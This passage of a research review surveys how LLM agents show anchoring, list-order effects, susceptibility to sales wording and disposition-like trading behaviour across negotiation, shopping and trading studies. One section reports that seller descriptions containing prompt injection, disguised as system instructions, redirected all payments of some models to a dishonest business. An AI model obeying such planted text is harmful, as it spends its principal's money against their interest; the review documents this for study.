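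The agents understood the information. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of the priorities that informed buyers attributed to the seller in their reasoning were correct. But when only the seller received the summary, the buyer benefited. On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the ideal contract, the buyer's average result rose from 0.65 to 0.72, while the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's fall is small enough to be chance, but informed sellers showed no sign of the gain they should have made. They often used the information to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return.

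This problem remained when each side had to state, before every offer, what it would give up and what it wanted in exchange. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient.

This is better evidence of anchoring than the correlations from Ríos and colleagues, because the prices are not rescaled by random numbers and the obvious alternative, that both prices reflect how much the two sides care about price, explains the results poorly. It is still not conclusive, because the agents chose their own openings and each opening price came with nine other terms. A seller who opens with a luxury interior and an extended warranty has reason to ask for a higher price at the start and to get one at the end. Price also made up only 17% of the buyer's utility, so the opening price was a small factor in how well the buyer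 did.

### Agents that hold their opening price and agents that give it up

All these experiments set one language model against another, which makes it hard to say which side caused the result. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the counterparty with a program in the TERMS-Bench benchmark. The program has a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and an attitude that ranges from conciliatory to aggressive. Fixed rules determine its offers, which GPT-5.2 puts into words but cannot change. Each of 13 models, most of them from 2026, played the same 1,800 negotiations, half as the buyer and half as the seller.

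Zhang and colleagues sorted the models by how their offers changed. Some opened with an ambitious price and stayed close to it, while others opened ambitiously and then conceded quickly. The last column gives the average share of the surplus that the models kept when they reached a deal.

| Style | Models | Share of surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor and hold | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.1 | 64–72% |
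| Balanced | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi K2.6 | 61–64% |
| Anchor and concede | Grok 4.20, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52–61% |
| Accept early | GPT-5.4 | 54% |
| Refuse often | GPT-4o-mini | 36% |

An ambitious opening therefore did little for a model that quickly abandoned it. Holding firm also risked losing the deal. When a deal was possible, GLM-5.1 always reached one as a buyer, but only 90% of the time as a seller.

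These styles describe how a model uses its own opening offer, not how it reacts to someone else's. The benchmark gives some evidence about those reactions, because the program made the first offer in half the negotiations. In that half, the gap between the best and worst models was 43 percentage points of surplus, only slightly narrower than the 46 points when the model opened. The differences between models thus seem to depend heavily on how they concede, and less on whether they make the first offer.

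Zhang and colleagues also tested whether poor inference caused the lost surplus. In each round, they gave the model the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the program's hidden traits, based on the program's actions so far. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best strategy they could calculate, and 18% for Grok 4.20. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the probabilities than without them. Like the car sellers, these models made little use of helpful information about the other side.

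A version of the benchmark with real products shows why an agent should not simply ignore the numbers it sees. Zhang and colleagues took price statistics for 831 Amazon products and set the hidden reservation prices around each product's usual price, which the agent could see. The range of allowed prices was so wide that the bargaining range typically covered about 1% of it, compared with about 25% in the original version, so an agent that did not start from the usual price had little chance of finding an acceptable one. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 71% of the available surplus, up from 69% in the original version, while Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 60% to 49%.

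### Separating anchoring from inference

TERMS-Bench comes close to the experiment that would separate bias from reasonable inference. When the program makes its first offer, a hidden random number called its harshness sets how far that offer is from its reservation price. If a seller's reservation price is 40 dollars and the highest allowed price is 100, the opening offer can range from about 52 to 88 dollars. Harshness is unrelated to the reservation price, so if buyers pay more after harsher openings from sellers with the same reservation price, the reservation price cannot be the cause.

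That comparison alone would not prove a bias, because the buyer cannot see the harshness. To the buyer, 88 is evidence of a higher limit than 52 is, so some increase in its offers is justified. Zhang and colleagues calculate exact probabilities that show how far the buyer's estimate of the limit should move. The models in TERMS-Bench also report their estimates, so a researcher could compare how far they move with how far they should, and count only the excess as anchoring.

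Another problem is that the program's later offers depend on its opening, since each starts from the one before. Suppose the seller gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit of 40 in each round. After opening at 88, it asks for about 74 and then 64. After opening at 52, it asks for about 48 and then 46. A buyer that is running out of time will pay more in the first case even if the opening had no effect on its judgement. The buyer's first counteroffer is therefore the cleanest measure, because it comes before the seller has made any concessions. To measure the effect on the final price as well, a researcher would have to script a seller whose later prices are the same after every opening.

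The most direct test would copy Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. The experimenter would show the buyer an opening price and tell it, truthfully, that the price was drawn at random and that the seller's limit and later offers do not depend on it. Only the opening price would change between runs, so if counteroffers consistently differed after high and low openings, the difference would be anchoring. None of these studies gave buyers this information about the opening price.

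A model could pass this test by ignoring a number it has been told is random, yet still give too much weight to an ordinary asking price in a real negotiation, where the price carries some information. In the example at the start of this section, a buyer should raise its estimate of the seller's cost by 10 dollars when the opening price goes from 70 to 80 in an ordinary sale, but should not change its estimate when the seller set the price by tossing a coin. A researcher who ran both versions could distinguish a buyer that adjusts correctly in both from one that adds 15 dollars in the ordinary sale.

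## List order, arrival order and sales wording in agents' purchases

An agent that buys from a list of sellers may pick one at its stated price without ever bargaining. Its choice can still depend on which seller it sees or hears from first and on how the sellers describe themselves.

### The steps of a delegated purchase

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The order in which options are listed, the order in which offers arrive, and the sellers' wording can affect the purchase at every step.

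| Step | What the agent does | What can tilt the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query | How many results come back |
| List | Reads names and descriptions | Place in the list, badges, sales wording |
| Contact | Asks some sellers about prices and amenities | Which sellers it writes to |
| Offers | Receives proposals one at a time | Which proposal arrives first |
| Payment | Accepts a proposal | Whether it waits for the others |

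In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft that includes all five steps, with language models acting for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent can search, send messages and pay, and a business's agent can answer and send order proposals. The search results give only names and descriptions, so the customer's agent has to ask for other details.

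The customers and businesses were invented, and the businesses were either restaurants or contractors. The larger version of each market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities, and a purchase satisfied the customer only if it included all of them. The customer's utility was

utility = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is the value of having the whole request met, *F* is 1 if the purchase meets it and 0 if not, and *P* is the price. Bansal and colleagues set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost 11 dollars on average, a fully suitable meal is worth 22 dollars to the customer. A restaurant that meets every requirement and charges 12 leaves the customer 10 dollars better off. One that charges 9 but has no live music leaves the customer 9 dollars worse off, so paying before checking the amenities is a costlier mistake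 than paying a slightly high price.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility when the search tool returned the three best matches for each request. Agents did worse with an ordinary keyword search that showed ten businesses per page, but the commercial models still beat an imaginary buyer that always chose the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored the amenities.

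### Taking the first offer

Agents in this market usually paid for the first proposal they received. They chose it 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. The effect was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues call this anchoring, but it is an order effect, because it depends on when a proposal arrives and not on a number in it.

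They put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, and warn that businesses would gain more from replying faster than from improving what they sell. The figure doesn't establish this, because it compares early proposals with late ones without measuring how much better a late proposal would have to be to win. In a companion test of list position, the three businesses were identical. If the proposals were just as alike, speed only decided between equal offers, and customers lost nothing when their agents took the first. To weigh speed against quality, an experimenter would have to make the late proposal cheaper or more suitable.

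A different test gives better evidence that customers lose out. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may not hold with more reasoning.

Most models wrote to only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them, but models that explored more did not get better results. Bansal and colleagues hypothesize that a longer list leads an agent to talk to more unsuitable businesses, some of which send their proposals early, so an agent that pays for the first proposal buys the wrong thing. They also suspect that the extra results confused GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

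### Place in the list

The order of the search results mattered much less in this market than the order of the proposals. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of the three identical businesses about equally often. Only the small Qwen3-4B had a strong preference. It chose the third business 57% of the time among restaurants and 67% of the time among contractors.

Agents that choose directly from a page behave differently, perhaps because they have no conversation between seeing the list and paying. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed three models a screenshot of a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied the prices, ratings, review counts and badges. All three models favoured the top row, but their preferred columns differed. GPT-4.1 preferred the first, Claude Sonnet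 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. If the products were identical, Claude would choose the one in the bottom right corner about 4.5% of the time, and about five times as often if it moved to the middle of the top row.

Allouah and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which position, badges and the logarithm of the price each add to or subtract from a product's appeal. If the top row adds *r* and each unit of log price subtracts *b*, a product that moves up a row keeps the same appeal when its price is multiplied by

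exp(*r*/*b*).

For Claude, *r* is 1.224 and *b* is 1.623, which gives a factor of about 2.1. The table shows the price increases that the top row and the shop's "Overall Pick" badge would offset.

| Model | Top row instead of bottom | "Overall Pick" badge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 113% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 138% |

The larger figures are rough because Allouah and colleagues kept their price changes small enough not to transform the market, and a doubled price is probably outside the range they tested. The position effect persisted when they told the models to ignore position and when they replaced the screenshot with a plain text list. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top, so sellers and principals cannot assume a model's bias will last.

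Product order also affects people's choices, but apparently less than it affects agents'. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that order moved people's choices by 4 percentage points, while agents' responses to order, price, ratings and nudges reached more than 90. Order affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano so strongly that better ratings could not overcome it. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports that agents operating graphical interfaces usually chose the first option shown. Telling them about a value the user holds, such as frugality, often led them to choose an option that suited that value better.

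In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) tested a wider and newer range of models, giving 28 of them 3,600 choices between two or three real New York hotels and repeating every choice with the order swapped. Five small open models (Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 0.6B, and the 8B versions of Llama 3 and 3.1) took the earlier hotel 88 to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the hotels themselves, though some still favoured one position. Mistral-Nemo 12B took the earlier hotel 81% of the time, and the larger Qwen3 models took it only about 20% of the time.

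In one choice, a three-star hotel cost 148 dollars a night and had a review score of 8.0, while a four-star hotel cost 281 dollars and scored 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper hotel, and Phi-4 Mini chose the more expensive one. An agent could have good reasons for either choice, but if a model nearly always takes the first hotel listed, the booking site's sort order determines whether it spends the extra 133 dollars a night.

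Kireyev also found large differences that list order does not explain. On the same two-hotel choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of 247 dollars a night and Phi-4 Mini at 393. These preferences were not entirely stable either. Phi-4 Mini's choices implied that it would pay 1,020 dollars for one more point of review score when it answered with a single letter, but 147 when it reasoned first. (The typical model would pay 269, and published estimates for human guests run from nothing to about 61.)

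When Kireyev gave models lists of five hotels, Llama 3.1 8B still chose the first one 61% of the time and Mistral-Nemo 56%. The other models given these longer lists chose it 2 to 10% of the time, less than the 20% expected by chance.

### What a sales phrase is worth

Sellers usually have more control over their descriptions than over their place in the list. Bansal and colleagues tested dishonest descriptions. One claimed a Michelin Guide listing and a James Beard nomination, another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, and a third used reports of contamination at nearby restaurants to frighten customers. Two more used prompt injection, which is text written to look like a system instruction that tells the agent what to choose.

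Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to any of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly unaffected by fake credentials, popularity claims and fear-based wording, though the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable. Prompt injections often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business, and fake credentials and popularity claims were especially effective on the two open models.

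A count of payments can show that a phrase worked, but not how much a customer might overpay because of it. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this by making price compete with the phrase. They showed a model two products with the same price, ratings and specifications, and added a sentence to the description of one. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, and recorded how often the model still recommended it. The sentence's price-equivalent is the smallest premium at which the model chooses the product no more than half the time. If *S*(*g*) is the share of choices it wins at a premium of *g*, then

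price-equivalent = the smallest *g* for which *S*(*g*) ≤ ½.

Each product was on the left in half of the trials and came with the sentence in half of them, so a preference for one position or one product could not explain the result.

For example, GPT-4o was told that one pair of headphones was a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers. When it compared headphones at equal prices, it recommended that pair in all 144 trials. The share fell to half when the pair cost 12.9% more, or about 17 dollars on a 130-dollar pair. Buecheler and colleagues find this point by drawing a straight line between the results at the two nearest price steps. For instance, if the share had been 55% at a premium of 12% and 22% at 18%, the line would cross one half at 12.9%.

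At equal prices, GPT-4o also chose the product with a bland factual sentence nearly every time, but it switched away once that product cost about 2% more. Without the price steps, the two sentences would have looked equally powerful. Choice rates at equal prices can even rank sentences in the opposite order from the premiums GPT-4o accepts for them. At equal prices, it chose the product with "only a few left" 95% of the time, and a product described as one that 9 out of 10 buyers keep 72% of the time. Yet the scarcity claim was worth a premium of only 1.6%, compared with 22.3% for the claim about buyers.

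The table gives price-equivalents for headphones, in percent. As a check on price sensitivity, the second column shows how often the model chose the more expensive of two identical products when their prices differed by 10%.

| Model | Chose dearer product | 10,000 customers | Expert endorsement | "9 out of 10 keep it" | Few left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9 | 19.8 | 22.3 | 1.6 |
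| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 18% | 9.8 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 13.4 | 14.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110 | 1.9 | over 110 | 1.2 |

Nova Micro's very large figures mainly reflect its low sensitivity to price. A low figure can likewise hide a strong effect. Claude Sonnet tended to choose the expert-endorsed product when prices were equal, but not when that product cost slightly more.

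Popularity can be a sign of quality, so paying more for a popular or recommended product isn't necessarily a mistake. GPT-4o's choices also depended on whether the endorser had relevant expertise. A recommendation from audio experts was worth about 2% on a coffee machine, compared with about 22% for one from relevant experts.

The sentence about buyers who keep the product is a cleaner test of framing, because it states the same fact as the other product's description, which said that 1 out of 10 buyers returns it. GPT-4o would therefore have paid about 29 dollars extra on a 130-dollar pair of headphones for the wording alone. Unlike the earlier tests with gambles, this test can show how much worse an option can get before a model stops choosing it. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and it was indifferent between the two wordings when the information appeared as a percentage instead of a fraction.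 Llama 3.3 70B was also indifferent between the two wordings.

Buecheler and colleagues advise against relying on the exact percentages. Rephrasing the task changed the larger percentages by up to 8 points, and the estimates for the 10,000-customer sentence ranged from 10% to more than 26% across six pairs of headphones.

### Praise for a tool that cannot do the job

Agents also choose among tools, such as services that send email or search the web, and often find them in public directories where providers describe their own tools. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested whether empty praise in these descriptions affects the choice. Two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, each received a request and two tools and had to call one of them.

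Combining four kinds of praise, such as "world-class" and a claim of popularity among developers, raised a tool's share of choices from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini. A checkable specification helped about as much as a single superlative. On three types of task that Wang held back until he had settled his analysis, the combination still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. He treats the main results as provisional until independent raters confirm that the phrases contain no real information.

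This may not harm the principal if both tools can do the job, so Wang also put the praise on a tool that could not. Neither model ever chose a tool that did not cover the required region or language, with or without praise. A numerical limit that was too low did not rule out a tool as reliably, and the table shows how often nano chose such a tool.

| Request | Limit of unsuitable tool | Limit of suitable tool | Wrong choice, no praise | Wrong choice, praise |
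|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| 15 web sources | 5 | 20 | 8% | 68% |
| A 5-minute program | 10 seconds | 30 minutes | 8% | 50% |
| A meeting of 40 | 5 | 100 | 5% | 35% |
| An email to 120 people | 3 | 500 | 0% | 20% |
| 250,000 rows of data | 1,000 | 10 million | 3% | 13% |

Mini made this mistake only in web search, where praise raised its wrong choices from 0 to 43%. Wang noticed the difference between regional and numerical limits after seeing the data, so it needs testing on new data. He suggests numerical limits are harder when the request and the limit use different units, or when the limit falls only slightly short of the request. Praise seems to have had more influence when checking the facts took more work.

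### Ties and real losses

As with the identical portfolios described earlier, an order effect does not harm the principal if it only decides between equally good options. It still affects the sellers, who may start competing for the top place.

Wang's results suggest that much of the order effect is of this harmless type. When the descriptions were identical, the tool at the top of the list won about 86% of the time, an advantage of 72 points. For nano, the advantage fell to 47 points when the descriptions were different but equally good, and to zero when only one tool covered the right region or language. However, in an earlier exploratory study by Wang, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral descriptions only 21% of the time.

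Buecheler and colleagues tested whether an order effect goes beyond ties by raising the price of the first of two otherwise identical products until the agent switched to the second. At equal prices, every model nearly always took the first. For the models that responded to price, being listed first offset a premium of at most 3.2%, or about 4 dollars on a 130-dollar item. It offset 14%, or about 18 dollars, for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B. These premiums are also a rough limit on what a principal could lose, because above them the agent mostly chooses the cheaper product.

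This limit is far lower than the near-doubling of price that Allouah and colleagues estimated for the top row. The products in their mock shop differed in brand, ratings and reviews, so no single fact settled the choice. The pairs that Buecheler and colleagues used differed only in price, which made the better choice obvious. Real shopping is usually more like the mock shop, so position may cost more in practice than the pairs suggest. A loss is also harder to prove there, because a more expensive product may be the better one.

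Some of the agents' choices are still clearly worse for the buyer. When Allouah and colleagues made one of eight otherwise identical products slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one product instead had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4o 72% of the time. The models made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger and a mistake would have hurt the buyer more.

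Commercial agents also fail for other reasons. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, November 2026) reported that shopping agents failed nearly half the time in a test by the payment company Visa. This overall rate doesn't show how many of the failures came from order or wording.

### When the first acceptable offer is good enough

Looking at more offers takes time and sometimes money, so a sensible buyer stops at some point. Suppose prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 60 dollars, and each further offer costs *c* dollars to obtain. A buyer who already has an offer of *p* will find a lower one next time with probability (*p* − 40)/20, and will then save (*p* − 40)/2 on average. The expected saving from one more offer is therefore

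(*p* − 40)² / 40.

The buyer should look at another offer if the expected saving is more than its cost, *c*, and otherwise accept the current one. If another offer costs 10 cents, the buyer should accept any price up to $42. If it costs $2.50, the limit rises to $50, and if it costs $10, the buyer should take the first offer whatever its price. Taking the first acceptable offer is therefore the best policy in this example, as long as the price the buyer considers acceptable reflects the cost of looking further.

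This defence does not work well for the agents in Magentic Marketplace. Their customers' utility depended only on the value of the purchase and its price, so waiting for another proposal did not reduce it. In a real market, waiting would take a little computing and some time, but an agent that has already written to several restaurants can usually spare both to read their replies. The defence also assumes that the agent has checked whether the offer is acceptable, which an agent that pays for a meal without asking about the live music has not done.

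Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, describes an experiment in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University had eight models choose between coffee products in a simulated shop called Tool-Lab. The models had to request each piece of information separately, and in some conditions each request cost a simulated 10 dollars. They were given either a vague goal or the specific goal of finding the lowest price per weight. The table shows how often the models chose the product with the lowest unit price.

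| Goal | Free requests | 10 dollars per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and requests were costly, the models often did not request the package's weight or the cents in the price. Without the weight, an agent cannot tell that a 500-gram bag for 12 dollars is better value than a 250-gram bag for 9 dollars. The separate field for cents was artificial, but some models still did not request the weight when Wadi and Ma put the whole price in one field.

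The drop from 89% to 29% may be reasonable. If the user had to pay the 10 dollars, checking the weight would usually cost more than it could save on a bag of coffee. By that standard, the models with the specific goal overspent, though they were following instructions. The experiment is better evidence that agents check less when checking costs more, and that a vague instruction leaves them to decide which facts to skip.

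*Paying to Know* (2026) proposes a general rule for agents that have to pay for product information. The agent estimates how much each fact is worth to the decision, buys the one that offers the most value for its price, and stops when the next fact is worth less than it costs. This is difficult because the agent has to estimate the value of facts it does not yet know. A model that wrongly assumes all the bags are the same size will place no value on checking the weight, even when checking is free.

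## Purchase prices and past returns in simulated asset trading

People tend to sell assets that have risen since they bought them and keep those that have fallen, which economists call the disposition effect. Suppose an investor owns two shares that both trade at 50 dollars, one bought at 40 and the other at 60, and expects the same return from each. Selling either share raises 50 dollars and gives up the same expected return, so the purchase price should not affect the choice, but an investor with the disposition effect tends to sell the share bought at 40.

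There are legitimate exceptions. Many tax systems tax a gain only when the investor sells and let a loss reduce the tax bill. This usually favours selling the share bought at 60, the opposite of the disposition effect. An investor who wants half of a portfolio in shares may sell some after a rise to restore that balance. An investor who thinks a share has become overpriced also has a good reason to sell it, so a test has to separate the effect of the purchase price from that of the investor's forecast.

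### A market with a known value

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, attempted this in a simulated market based on a classic 1988 experiment with people. Twenty agents running the same model each started with 100 units of cash and 4 shares, and traded for 20 periods after three practice rounds. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. After the last period, the experimenters bought back every share for 14 units. A share was worth 14 throughout, because 14 units of cash earn 0.7 in interest, the same as the average dividend:

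0.7 / 0.05 = 14.

The instructions stated this value and told the agents to act as rational traders who maximise their final wealth. In each period, the agents forecast the price for the current period and for two, five and ten periods ahead, updated their notes, and submitted buy and sell orders. A program then set the single price at which the most shares would trade. Agents could not borrow money or sell shares they did not own.

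Ouyang and Sui also ran mixed markets with 12 agents from each of two models. The fourteen models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, and newer models have since replaced all of them.

### How much a gain affected selling

An agent had a gain if the last market price was above the average price it had paid. Ouyang and Sui tested whether agents with a gain were more likely to submit more sell orders than buy orders, using a regression of the form

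P(sell) = *a* × gain + *b* × forecast + adjustments for agent, round and simulation,

where gain is 1 or 0 and forecast is the agent's own average forecast. Without the forecast, *a* was 0.039, meaning that a gain raised the probability of selling by 3.9 percentage points. With the forecast it was 3.3 points. Ouyang and Sui conclude that the purchase price affects the agents' trades separately from their beliefs about the future.

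But the gain variable probably captures more than the purchase price. The agents received their first four shares for free, and Ouyang and Sui treated these as bought at 14. An agent that never bought more shares therefore had a gain exactly when the price was above 14, which is also when shares were overpriced and selling made sense. Including the forecasts doesn't fully solve this, because they were forecasts of market prices up to ten periods ahead, not of the guaranteed 14 at the end. In a version without the adjustments for round and simulation, adding the forecasts cut the effect from 5.0 points to 1.6, which suggests that agents with a gain tended to expect lower returns.

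A better test would compare agents in the same round of the same market, which face the same price but paid different amounts for their shares. Adjusting for the round and the simulation separately does not make this comparison. The regression also pools all the models, so it doesn't show which of them had the bias.

### Past returns and bubbles

The agents' forecasts followed recent price changes. A 10% rise in the latest period raised the return they expected over the next ten periods by about 4.4 percentage points, although the share's value had not changed. Such a forecast may be reasonable if a trader expects others to chase the rising price. In these markets, an excess of buy orders in one period did predict a higher price in the next.

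On average, prices rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, but the models differed greatly. The table shows the typical distance of the price from 14, measured by root mean squared error.

| Model | Single-model markets | Mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 | 5.5 |
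| Grok 3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | under 0.1 | 1.4 |

These differences may explain why an earlier study with a similar design, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), found prices close to the share's value and only weak bubbles. A steady price may also reflect a lack of trading rather than skill. In the single-model markets of DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, the agents' portfolios were all worth the same, which suggests that they hardly traded.

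Ouyang and Sui also had DeepSeek score the agents' notes for 20 patterns of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the notes contained more trend-following and more plans to resell at a higher price. Some agents therefore bought shares that they knew were overpriced. An agent that values a share at 14 can pay 18 for it without being inconsistent if it expects to sell at 20, but whoever holds the share at the end gets 14.

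### Changing the instructions

Ouyang and Sui then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged each of the 20 patterns. The table gives the results for six of these patterns. The result under the original instructions was 16.96.

| Pattern | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that this time is different | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following price trends | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
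| Extrapolating past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Disposition effect | 15.22 | 16.45 |
| Loss aversion | 14.09 | 16.80 |

The paper's text describes these figures as scores for each pattern, but they look like average prices, because the baseline is the same for every pattern and the scores for the agents' notes run only from 0 to 1.

On that reading, discouraging trend-following and similar ideas brought prices closer to 14. The instructions about the disposition effect made no statistically clear difference, though encouraging it seemed to lower the price, which makes sense because agents that sell after a rise add to the supply of shares. Ouyang and Sui do not report whether agents told to avoid the disposition effect stopped selling their winners, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer can remove the bias this way.

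### Other tests of the purchase price

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, report almost no disposition effect in four older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models scored 0.06 when prompted to act as analytical investors, compared with 1.60 for people. A profile meant to bring out the bias raised the models' score only to 0.21.

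These figures are hard to interpret. A common measure divides the share of gains that investors sell by the share of losses they sell, so 1 means no bias and 0.06 would mean a strong preference for selling losers. If the measure were instead the difference between the two shares, 0.06 would indeed be close to no bias, but a human score of 1.60 would be impossible because the difference cannot exceed 1.

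Past prices other than the purchase price can also matter. If an investor buys at 300 dollars and the price rises to 400 and then falls to 350, the investor has gained 50 since buying but lost 50 since the peak. Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, report that some models sold assets that had gained value more readily than assets that had lost value, and that their attitude to risk also depended on an asset's highest and lowest past prices.

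Pavlov (2026) may be the most direct test of newer models. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it found a disposition effect in frontier models asked which of two positions to sell. If the positions differ only in purchase price, this design avoids the main problem with the simulated market. Zhang also cites a 2026 study by Cataneo in which the behaviour of agents trading Brazilian equities depended on which company supplied the model. The evidence was strongest for how often the agents traded, which could be a difference in style rather than an inconsistency.

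Better forecasting may not remove the disposition effect, because an agent can have a good forecast and still not follow it. Bini, Cong and colleagues found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) that more advanced models often gave rational answers about beliefs but more human-like answers about preferences. In an investment experiment, Zheng found in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (2026) that irrelevant positive images made models choose a risky asset 16.8 percentage points more often, while their estimates of its chances hardly changed.

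### When several models recommend buying

A bias shared by many trading agents could make them all buy or sell at once. Zhang collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks from February to November 2026, but does not report the model versions. Claude recommended selling in 1.8% of its calls, Gemini in 8.5% and DeepSeek in 27.5%. All three made a call on the same stock 189 times, and they agreed on buying in 97.0% of these cases in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall.

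The correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.96. Zhang converts this into an effective number of independent models,

3 / (1 + 2ρ),

which comes to 1.03. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for three independent models of the same average accuracy. Asking three models was therefore little better than asking one.

This correlation does not by itself show a bias. Models that all recommend buying are right or wrong together, and they may agree because they are responding to the same good news. Zhang also left out "hold" recommendations, so the 189 cases exclude every day on which a doubtful model chose to hold. The accuracy figures are better evidence of excessive optimism. In calm markets, nearly all of Claude's and Gemini's calls were to buy, and they were right 48.1% and 49.7% of the time, although the stocks rose over 53.2% of the periods. (When all three recommended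 buying, they were right 61.9% of the time, before any adjustment for risk.)

Like the stated probabilities described earlier, forecasts can be too optimistic without being inconsistent, but that optimism can still lose money. Zhang simulated buying $500,000 of stock on each of Claude's buy recommendations, without ever selling. By late November, after a sharp sell-off, this strategy had lost $63.9 million on $544.2 million of purchases. A version that limited each stock to five open purchases, and sold one whenever DeepSeek recommended selling, gained $1.5 million on $114.4 million of purchases.

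### Trading with real money

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) give a much larger record from two systems that their company ran. In the first, copies of Qwen3-235B managed 3,505 accounts that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. The accounts traded 12 memecoins, which are highly speculative tokens. The median account lost about half its value, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit. The second system ran from June to August, mostly with simulated money at live prices. In a sample from late in that period, its agents made money on 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for human retail traders on the same exchange.

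Losses like these don't show that the agents were inconsistent, because they could also come from poor forecasts or from fees, which were 2.3% of each trade in the first system. A pattern that looks like the disposition effect can also arise without it, because when a token falls, most of the accounts that still hold it will be at a loss, whatever their reasons for holding. Of 908 accounts that bought a token on its launch day, 82 still held it when Barton and colleagues checked, and 89% of those were at a loss.

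The agents in the second system also chased past returns. They bought assets that had risen by more than 0.75% in the past hour about 2.5 times as often as expected from the number of such opportunities. On average, the price had risen by 1.4% in the four hours before a purchase but showed no clear change in the four hours after. If the agents expected the rise to continue, they forecast poorly, but their purchases may have been consistent with that expectation.

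Barton and colleagues found clearer inconsistency when they gave models the same recorded situation three times and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed the asset or the direction of its trade in 35% of cases, and two Qwen 3.7 models did so in 90 to 95%. These changes had no measurable cost, because the models' picks were about as good as random ones.

A trading rule that uses the purchase price can even help. In the second system, automatically selling at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position, mostly by preventing very large losses, though the agents would still have been unprofitable.

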